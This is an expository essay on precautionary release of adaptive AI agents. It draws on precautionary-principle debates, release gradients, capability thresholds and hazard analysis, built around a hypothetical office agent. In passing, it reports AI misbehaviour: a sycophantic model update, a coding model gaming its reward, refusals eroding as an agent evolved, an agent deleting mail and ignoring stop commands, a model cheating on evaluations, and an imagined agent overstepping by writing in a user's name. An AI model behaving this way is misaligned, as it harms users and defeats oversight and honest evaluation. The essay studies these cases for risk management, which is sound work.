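# Precautionary design and release of highly adaptive AI systems

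## What makes an adaptive system hard to release safely

An adaptive system is a machine whose behaviour can change after its makers have tested it. Examples include a chatbot whose developer replaces the underlying model every few weeks and a program that writes notes to itself and acts on them the next day. Precautionary design and release is the set of practices that engineers and organisations use to decide whether, when and how to release such a machine while they are still unsure what harm it could do. Much of this practice comes from older fields such as medicine, aviation and nuclear power. AI developers now apply parts of it to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

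Other writers use "adaptive" more narrowly. In the European Union's AI Act (*AI Act Documents*), adaptiveness means a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions as well as to answer. They call an agent stateful if it keeps a memory between turns, adaptive if it revises that memory from experience, and self-evolving if it makes the revisions itself as it runs. The wider sense is more useful to anyone who has to rely on a test result, because a developer's update, or a new method the system finds partway through a task, can also make the result out of date.

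The running example is a hypothetical office agent that a software company sells to other firms. It can read, send and delete mail, and open, edit and move files. Its memory persists between sessions, so a preference a user states on Monday still applies on Thursday. The developer retrains the model every month. The agent runs one million sessions a day across all customers, so a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions occurs about ten times a day.

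### How a test result goes out of date

The most obvious way a released system changes is through its developer's updates. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and by that Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and urging them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check.

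OpenAI did test the combined model. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluation and A/B results and released it. No pre-launch evaluation measured sycophancy, so testing the new version did not reveal this fault. The office agent has the same problem every month. March's results describe only March's model, and rerunning the same tests in April will catch only the kinds of fault that somebody had already thought to look for.

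A system can also learn in use, and one way is by updating its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, does this with its coding model Composer. Cursor turns users' reactions into reward signals, recalculates the weights and ships a new version as often as every five hours. It runs a set of evaluations on each version first, but Composer still learned at one point to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The team noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward.

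Learning of this sort is still uncommon. The weights of most deployed language models stay fixed, as Chen and colleagues note, but an agent built on fixed weights can change all the same, through its memory, its tools and its written procedures. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write such an agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W), for model, memory, tools and workflow. After each task an update rule f produces the next agent:

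θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where τ is the record of what the agent did and r the feedback it received. A test before release measures the agent at the start, θ₀. After a thousand tasks users are dealing with θ₁₀₀₀, and M may be identical in the two.

One of their experiments shows how much difference the rest can make. They had a coding agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through three rounds of a standard set of software repairs and distil strategies from its own attempts. They then sent it requests for harmful code. The agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4 per cent without the strategies to 54.4 per cent with them in context. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, which leaves about a quarter that the agent neither refused nor fulfilled. Nobody had attacked the agent or changed its weights. The experiment covered one agent design on one model, so the size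 of the drop may not carry over to others.

According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), agents store episodes that earned good feedback and later retrieve them for tasks that look similar. In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models hand-written memories of such episodes, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, several of the models repeated the previously rewarded behaviour against the interests of the user or the firm. Similarly, an office agent that was once thanked for sharing a file quickly could go on to share files when doing so harms the user or the firm.

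An agent can also cause harm when its memory loses an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, connected an agent running on OpenClaw, software for autonomous agents, to her real inbox. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, was that the real inbox was so much larger that it triggered compaction, a step in which the agent condenses its working memory, and that the instruction to wait was lost in the process. The agent began deleting mail. It continued after she sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer.

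Her weeks of testing were sound evidence about a small inbox. Engineers judge a system safe for particular users, tasks, permissions and surroundings, which they call its operating conditions. In her case, these turned out to include the volume of mail. Operating conditions are harder to list for a general system than for a specialised one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most risk standards for AI predate frontier models and address narrow systems, whereas a frontier system's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the software around it.

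A system can also find another way to its goal when neither its weights nor its stored memory has changed. Suppose users ask the office agent to get contracts signed by Friday. In every test, it sends polite reminders. In the field, when the reminders go unanswered, it writes to the signatory's boss in the user's name. The tests covered only some of the ways to get a signature, and a more persistent model tries more ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar problem from limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Persistence gave the model more opportunities for unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

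A system that finds new ways to reach a goal can make its test results unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, on a suite of software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and the model's measured performance depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the attempts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared, so the post is unlikely to be slanted against the company.

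### Release as a scale

Release is any step that gives a system more users, more permissions or more ways to affect the world. The office agent's release therefore begins when the developer's own staff first connect it to their mail. Letting it send messages without a person's approval is a further release, even if no new customer signs up.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A fully closed model may still be in heavy use inside the company that developed it. After an incident involving its models and the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. The table below therefore starts with internal use and takes its examples from the *International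 AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Step | Who can use the system | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Access and permissions |
| Staged access | Chosen testers, or a share of users | Access, group by group |
| Hosted access | The public, through a particular application (Midjourney v7) | Access, and the version everyone gets |
| API access | Other firms' programs, sometimes with the right to fine-tune the model (GPT-5) | The same, at the price of disrupting products built on it |
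| Downloadable weights | Anyone, on their own computers (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Later versions only; copies stay in circulation |
| Fully open | Anyone, with training data and code as well | Later versions only |

With API access, and in the rows above it in the table, every request passes through an interface that the developer runs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with naming this arrangement "structured access", under which a developer can enforce rules of use, monitor what happens and revoke access. The developer loses these controls over anyone who has downloaded the weights. The last two rows differ in what else becomes public. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, reserve "fully open" for models whose source code, weights, training data and documentation are all available, whereas developers withhold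 some of these when a model is only downloadable.

Even in the upper rows, a rollback does not undo everything. It returns users to an earlier version of the system, but it does not recall the mail that the later version sent. It also takes time. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to roll GPT-4o back, and some four days passed between the end of the rollout and the end of the rollback, although a quick change to the model's standing instructions reduced the harm about halfway through. At a million sessions a day, the office agent would run four million sessions on a faulty version in four days.

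### The Collingridge dilemma

All this worsens a problem that David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in its life a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example, as retold in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), was the car. In 1908 the design and use of cars were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time these effects were easy to see, too much else depended on the car for it to be changed easily.

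More study before launch cannot fully resolve the dilemma, because some effects do not exist until after launch. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, they become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

Collingridge therefore gave up on prediction and looked for ways to keep decisions correctable. A decision is correctable, in his sense, if people can find and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage. Genus and Stirling conclude that decision-makers should keep several options open, prefer choices with low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and prefer many small units to a few large ones. For the office agent, this would favour a hosted service over downloadable weights, and a monthly update that leaves last month's model ready to run.

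Croy objects that correctability costs money, and a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. That depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge held to be unknowable at the start. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced the monitoring of exhaust fumes. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, the less flexible option may be the reasonable one. He would accept a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be correctable, and he thinks people can make some predictions about most technologies. The objection seems right, though limited. A developer of the office agent can estimate fairly well the cost of keeping a spare copy of last month's model or delaying by a week. The harm these measures would prevent is harder to estimate, but the decision has to include some forecast of it, however rough.

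The dilemma is also different for adaptive software than it was for cars. Developers keep control for longer because they can replace a hosted model in a day, but they give up most of that control once they publish the weights. Knowledge does not accumulate as it did with cars, because the system keeps changing. A year of experience with the office agent covers twelve models and many memories, most of which have since changed.

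### Practices from older industries

The vocabulary of AI release draws on fields where people have had to act before they knew enough. The precautionary principle, from environmental policy, is the rule that a serious possible harm may justify protective action before anyone has proved it, though versions differ a good deal in what they require. The safety case comes from industries such as nuclear power, offshore oil and railways. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the operator is responsible for making it. Staged release means widening access in steps, with a decision at each step to continue, hold or withdraw. Drug trials work this way, moving from a few volunteers to larger groups of patients, and software firms do something similar when they send an update to a small share of users first.

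Safety work took much of its practice in reporting incidents and near misses from aviation. An incident is an event that causes harm or breaks a safety limit, and a near miss is an event that could have done so but did not. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm under some conditions. In Yue's case, the hazard arose when compaction removed her instruction, because the agent then had permission to delete emails but no instruction to wait. The instruction had been her main safeguard, a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, but it was stored in memory that the agent could condense. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) classed the event as an incident because the agent malfunctioned and deleted hundreds of emails without her consent. If she had reached the computer before the first deletion, the same fault would have been a near miss.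 People could have learned as much from it, but they would have been far less likely to hear about it.

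## Setting the level of caution before the test results arrive

Before testing the office agent's April update, its developer has to decide what results would allow its release and who has the burden of proof if the results are unclear. It is much easier to decide both honestly in March, before the results arrive, because a team that wants to release can usually find a reading of the results that permits it. Environmental policymakers have long tried to write such rules in advance, and most of the arguments about these rules come from their field.

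### The burden of proof

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Somebody still has to show that the threat is serious and that the measure is worth its cost.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger statement. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which helped convene the meeting, published it as *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious, and sets no condition about cost. It places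 the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The group also wanted decisions to involve the people affected and to consider every alternative, including no action.

Suppose a few customers complain that the office agent has attached the wrong files to outgoing mail, and nobody has found the cause. If the leaks are serious, a developer following Rio could not refuse a cheap remedy, such as asking users to confirm each attachment, just because the cause is unproven. Before anyone used the April update, a developer following Wingspread would have to show that it does not leak files. No number of tests can show that with certainty, so this reversed burden of proof works only if someone also states how much proof is enough.

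Some older industries state the acceptable risk as a number, and Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. If the office agent just met the aviation limit, with sessions in place of flight hours, its million sessions a day would produce about one such failure every 1,000 days.

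The right number depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this as the argument from inductive risk, which holds that deciding whether a hypothesis has enough evidence involves a value judgement. Wrongly calling a product safe has different consequences from wrongly calling it dangerous, so a developer has to weigh the two, even if nobody records that judgement.

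### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who create a risk, gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including inaction, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. He still thinks regulators may sensibly act on an unproven risk, just as people buy smoke alarms.

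Delaying a release can also cause harm. Suppose the April update closes a security hole that could let outsiders read customers' mail, but may also delete files the March version would have left alone. Shipping the update could harm customers, and so could holding it back, so a rule that forbids anything potentially harmful forbids both.

Sunstein attributes the precautionary principle's appeal to how people think about risk. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to neglect probabilities. They also trust nature too much and overlook the side effects of regulation. When people see only one of the risks, the principle seems to give a clear answer. Inside a company, the same habits may favour release, because a missed launch date is easier to picture than a harm nobody has seen yet.

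Steel treats the objection as half of a dilemma. Critics call the weak form of the precautionary principle trivial, since no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions, and the strong form incoherent, for Sunstein's reason. Steel rejects several simple solutions. One is to require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies, but the side effects of the precaution may meet that minimum too. Another is to consider only the danger the precaution is meant to prevent. Under that rule, doctors who give surgical patients antibiotics to prevent infection would ignore the growth of resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no justification for this.

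Steel's own version of the precautionary principle has three adjustable parts: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, quotes a formulation that Steel favours. In it, the harm is a catastrophe, the required knowledge is a scientifically plausible mechanism, and the precaution is to phase out the activity or restrict it significantly.

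Proportionality then limits how anyone may fill in the parts. It has two requirements, according to *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, another review of the book, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Consistency means that a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that it would also recommend against. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement. On climate change, for example, Steel argues that warming could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050. He does not count that cost as a catastrophe, so the version that recommends the tax does not also recommend against it.

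The same procedure works on the April update. Suppose the developer's rule is not to run any version that could plausibly cause customers to permanently lose files or privacy. Holding the update fails the consistency test because it leaves the March version running, with its security hole. Shipping the update unchanged also fails, because it has permission to delete files. Shipping it with that permission switched off passes, and so does closing the service. Switching off the permission is the more efficient of these two options, because customers lose only one function.

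The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel's argument depends mostly on words such as "catastrophe" and "irreversible", which he leaves vague. The reviewer also accuses him of counting the same harm two or three times: when scientists set their standards of evidence, when governments choose a precautionary approach, and when regulators apply it. Boyer is more persuaded, but he notes that Steel's approach is not a ready-made rule and still needs value judgements. Steel's reply answers the charge of paralysis, but it gives little protection against a developer who decides what counts as a catastrophe after seeing the test results.

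### What waiting is worth

A developer can use consistency and efficiency to decide which precautions are eligible, but not whether another month of testing is worthwhile. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem. They asked when to develop wild land if nobody can restore it afterwards and people will later learn more about the value of keeping it. They concluded that losing the chance to choose differently counts against going ahead. A project can therefore be worth postponing even if its expected value is positive and the person deciding has no special dislike of risk.

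Suppose the April update has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. The developer and its customers gain 10 if it is safe and lose 50 if it is harmful. Waiting a month for a test loses them 2, and the developer does not ship a version that fails.

| Choice | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0.9 × 10 − 2 | 7 |
| Wait for a test that catches half the harmful cases | 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 − 2 | 4.5 |
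| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 2 | 2 |
| Release now, if undoing the harm limits the loss to 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |

The perfect test nearly doubles the value of the update, while a month's delay that yields no new information halves it. If the developer can undo the harm at a loss of 5, releasing now is worth more than running even the perfect test first, which is why Collingridge prefers decisions that can be corrected.

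If p is the chance of harm, d the share of harmful versions that the test catches, L the loss and c the cost of waiting, then waiting beats releasing now when

p × d × L > c

With the figures above, the test has to catch more than 40 per cent of harmful versions to be worth waiting for. If the test is perfect, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 4 per cent. With a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, that threshold falls to 0.04 per cent. A developer who cannot estimate p precisely may still be able to tell whether it is above the threshold.

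Real tests also fail some safe versions. The test that catches half the harmful cases is better than immediate release by only 0.5, and it loses that advantage if it wrongly stops more than about one safe version in eighteen. Waiting may also do more harm than it appears to, as Sunstein's argument implies. If the month's delay does 6 units of harm by leaving the security hole open, waiting for a perfect test is worth 3 and the developer should release now.

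Sometimes nobody can put even a rough figure on p. Steel discusses two rules that other writers have proposed for such cases, maximin and minimax regret, and points out that they can conflict, as they do here. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −50 for releasing now, −2 for waiting for the perfect test and 0 for never releasing, so under this rule the developer never releases. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best possible choice is smallest. That shortfall is 50 for releasing now, 10 for never releasing and 2 for waiting, so under this rule the developer waits. Maximin would stop almost any product that could conceivably do harm, so minimax regret is more usable for a developer.

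### How often precaution turns out to be mistaken

Opponents of the precautionary principle often claim that it produces many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner checked this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They collected 88 alleged cases from the literature and from interviews, most of which came from a few critical authors. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was absent.

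The four cases that passed were the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, the warning label on saccharin in 1977, the American restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. By a count of the full list, 28 of the other cases were real risks and 32 were still undecided. In 11, no regulator had acted. In seven, the critics had looked at only one of the risks involved, and in six the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

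The list contains only measures that critics had complained about, so four out of 88 does not show how often precaution fails. The definition also favours regulators when a case is undecided. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless and regulated, the total would rise to 36, or 41 per cent. The total excludes alarms without regulation, even harmful ones such as the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, which led British parents to vaccinate fewer children. A survey of this kind also cannot include products that nobody developed because a rule discouraged them.

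Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and printed the whole list so that others could try. Tickner's participation in the Wingspread meeting is relevant because so much of the sorting is a matter of judgement. The study gives good reason to distrust lists of false alarms, but its broader conclusion, that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, needs evidence about precautionary measures in general.

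The swine flu case is the most instructive for anyone planning a release. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a strain resembling the influenza of 1918. Federal advisers met in March, and most of them favoured vaccinating the whole population. One suggested making and stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this idea. By some accounts, its leading members rejected it during a break because they thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since in the 1957 epidemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the large outbreaks began.

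The government vaccinated 40 million people and the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the programme. Hansen and Tickner do not think the original decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew and how many lives were at stake. But giving a new vaccine to so many people was itself a very large release, and the stockpile would have let officials learn more first.

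Hansen and Tickner also observe that a false alarm does less damage when people have an alternative. The restrictions on irradiated food had little effect on consumers because better hygiene could achieve much the same result. Similarly, if the office agent's developer wrongly holds the April update but keeps the March model running, customers miss a month of improvements but still have a working product.

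### Matching containment to risk at Asilomar

Biologists faced a similar decision in February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Researchers had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg had called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could infect people if it escaped, and there had been no accidents to learn from.

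The scientists at the conference decided that most experiments could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk. Under their summary statement, which Berg and four colleagues published later that year, work of minimal risk needed only ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier work needed stricter facilities and a biological barrier, such as host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to postpone a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as methods improved and knowledge of the risks grew.

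In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the approach into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Over the following years, experiments suggested that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in people, and nobody traced an illness to the new techniques. The institutes began to relax the rules within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The strict period could have been the kind of waiting that Arrow and Fisher recommend rather than a false alarm, since most research went ahead under containment while scientists found out how dangerous it was.

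Critics have focused on what the meeting left out. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, excluding biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. The historian Susan Wright has argued that this narrowing suited researchers who wanted to get back to work. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha object that a small group of scientists defined the problem as one for experts and gave the public little part in it. These objections do not undermine matching containment to risk, but they show that this approach covers only the risks that someone has chosen to consider.

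### Capability thresholds

AI developers rarely have figures like those in aviation. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk. It indicates what a model could help someone do, but often leaves out who might try and how well the targets can defend themselves. This makes safeguards harder to justify, because they are not tied to a particular accident or attack.

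METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a written threshold might look like, though METR does not present the contents as its own recommendation. One sample tier covers a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking functions. For every risk, the framework must define at least one tier beyond what the company's models can already do, so that the rules for that tier are set before a model reaches it.

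In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer, and rated its biological capability "High" as a precaution. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model meets that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but released it with the safeguards for the High level, including automated monitors for dangerous biological content. The company had described its preparations for that level a month earlier.

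On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the next level up in cybersecurity, "Critical". A model is at that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Although the evaluations were only preliminary, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its agentic uses, including those in training.

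The phrase "cannot rule out" places the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread Statement does, but only for a severe harm defined beforehand. It also gives the developer a good reason to improve its tests, because under OpenAI's rule a company with poor tests can rule out fewer dangers and so faces more restrictions. If safeguards depended on proof of danger, poor tests would instead lead to fewer restrictions. However, the phrase sets no standard for ruling something out, and the company judges for itself when it has done so.

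Taking precautions against a danger that nobody has ruled out has definite drawbacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI slowed development of the model and accepted that its release might be late. A member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The delay also affects defenders, who cannot use a model that is on hold. OpenAI argues that models like Astra should help them find flaws before attackers do. Competitors may also carry on, as Anthropic argued in February 2026 when it dropped its own pledge to pause.

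Most such holds may also prove unnecessary. In the April example, nine updates out of ten are safe, so a developer who always waits for the perfect test will delay nine safe versions for every harmful one it stops. Waiting is still worth 7 against 4. But a company that follows this policy will eventually accumulate apparent false alarms, and it will need to explain in advance why it expects them.

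A threshold written after the results arrive does little to constrain a release, because the people writing it already know how the model scored. They can set it just above the score or choose a more flattering comparison. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem with judging a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to a baseline. Companies choose different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors' models, and the total risk can climb even if no single release seems to raise it much. If each monthly version of the office agent is allowed to make 5 per cent more errors than the last, every version can pass, and after a year the agent could be making about 80 per cent more errors.

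Thresholds sometimes need revision, as the rules after Asilomar did. A developer can allow for this by letting one version's results change the threshold only for the next version. The office agent's developer might write in March that the April model will ship with file deletion switched off if it deletes even one file without permission in 10,000 test sessions, or if the team does not finish the test in time. If the rule later proved too strict, the developer could relax it for the May model, but the April model would still ship without deletion.

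## Finding what could go wrong

The rule that keeps the April model from deleting files works only because someone foresaw that deletion could be dangerous. Hazard analysis is a methodical way of imagining such dangers before testing starts. Engineers developed most of its methods for machines whose parts and uses they could list.

### From losses to assumptions

The team starts by writing down the operating conditions. For the office agent, these might be employees of firms with up to 5,000 staff, working in English on mail and files, with a memory up to a year old. The team also needs to consider uses it did not intend. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A developer could easily foresee, for example, that a salesman might misuse the agent to write to 10,000 strangers.

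Next, the team lists the losses it wants to avoid. For the office agent, it might choose three: outsiders learn something confidential, a customer loses money or a legal right, and a customer permanently loses work. The team then works back from each loss to the hazards that could lead to it. One hazard is a state in which an outsider has a file that nobody cleared for them. The developer cannot control whether the outsider opens the file, but it can try to keep the system out of that state.

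The team then traces how each hazard could arise. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a scenario include the initiating event, the conditions that must hold, the steps in causal order, the barriers that may succeed or fail, and the final harm. Suppose a user asks the agent to send "the latest budget" to a supplier. Two files in the folder have that name, and one lists employees' salaries. The agent attaches that one, the user approves the message without opening the file, and the supplier sees the salaries.

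In this scenario, users don't check attachments before approving them, though the team may have assumed they would. The last step is to record every such assumption, along with the person responsible for it and a sign that would show it had failed.

### Parts that break and parts that work

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail, the effects of each failure and the existing controls. For the office agent, they would list that the mail server could go down or that the address book could return an old address. FMEA is good at finding single failures with serious effects, but it is less useful when harm requires several things to happen together.

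A fault tree shows which combinations of causes could produce an unwanted event. The analyst starts with the event and works back to its causes, joining them with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one is enough. An event tree works forward from an initiating event, tracing what follows if each safeguard succeeds or fails. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both methods.

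A small fault tree for the office agent might have "a confidential file leaks" at the top. Below it, joined by AND, are "the agent attaches the wrong file" and "the user approves it anyway". Suppose the agent sends 200,000 messages a day outside its customers' firms, gets the attachment wrong once in 10,000 messages, and users miss one wrong file in ten. The number of leaks per day is then

200,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 2

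The one in ten has to be the rate at which users miss the files the agent gets wrong. A file name that misled the agent will often mislead the user too, so users who catch nine in ten obvious mistakes may catch fewer of these. If they miss half, ten files leak each day. Most current risk models for AI assume that such quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that could be related.

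Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the early 2000s that most accidents in complex systems that depend on software begin with unsafe interactions between parts that are each "working as designed", as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises her argument. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, for example, overdosed patients in the 1980s because of errors in its software. In the budget scenario, too, the search finds a file with the right name, the mail server delivers the message and the approval button records a click, so an FMEA limited to broken parts would not find the problem.

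Leveson and John Thomas turned this view into a method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which they explain in *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts define the losses and hazards, then draw the system as a set of controllers (people, programs or organisations) that give commands and receive feedback. They look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, then work out why a controller might give them. Each controller bases its commands on a process model, its representation of what it controls. Thomas writes in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2013) that accidents often happen when this model is wrong.

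The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than other methods is mixed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a published safety case for controlling an AI system and concluded that it can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. This doesn't show that STPA is better than FMEA or fault trees, which are also structured. STPA's developers report that it found the same causes as these older methods and additional ones, many of them in software. However, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman et al., 2019) applied both methods to a collision-avoidance system for cars and concluded that the results were similar. The better argument for using STPA on the office agent is that wrong beliefs and badly timed actions are likely to cause more of the agent's accidents than broken parts.

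### Sending a message outside the company

One action the office agent can take is sending a message to someone outside the user's company. The user instructs the agent, and the agent commands the mail server. The agent's process model includes its beliefs about who the recipient is, which file is current and what the user has approved. These beliefs come from the user's instructions, the mail thread, the files and the agent's own memory. A command can be unsafe in four ways. For each one, the team derives at least one constraint, a rule the system must obey.

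**A message isn't sent in time.** A user asks the agent to send a notice to a supplier before a contract renews on 30 June. The agent drafts the notice and waits for approval, but the user assumes it was sent, and the contract renews for another year. To prevent this, the agent must warn the user about any unsent message while there is still time to send it.

In the budget scenario, a message is **sent when it should not be**. One constraint is that no message may leave the company until the user has seen the recipient's full address and the contents of each attachment. A list of file names would not be enough, because the file name caused the mistake.

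A more difficult case arises only after the agent's memory has changed. In March a user tells the agent that it may send Anna, a consultant, the prices for the spring tender without asking again. Later the agent condenses its memory and keeps only "Anna may receive prices". In September Anna is working for a rival bidder, and the agent sends her the prices for the autumn tender. No test of a newly installed agent would reveal this, because the shortened permission does not exist yet. The team therefore also has to test the agent with memories that are months old. A stored permission must keep its original wording, purpose and expiry date, and the agent must ask again if any of these is missing.

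**An agent can send a message at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** For example, a manager approves an offer at ten o'clock, a colleague changes the price in the attached file at eleven, and the agent sends it at noon. Each step is allowed, but the manager has not approved the new price. The constraint ties approval to one exact version of a message and its attachments, so any later edit cancels it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports a similar hazard, in which software that uses a language model to help with safety analysis emails a report before anyone has resolved its validation errors.

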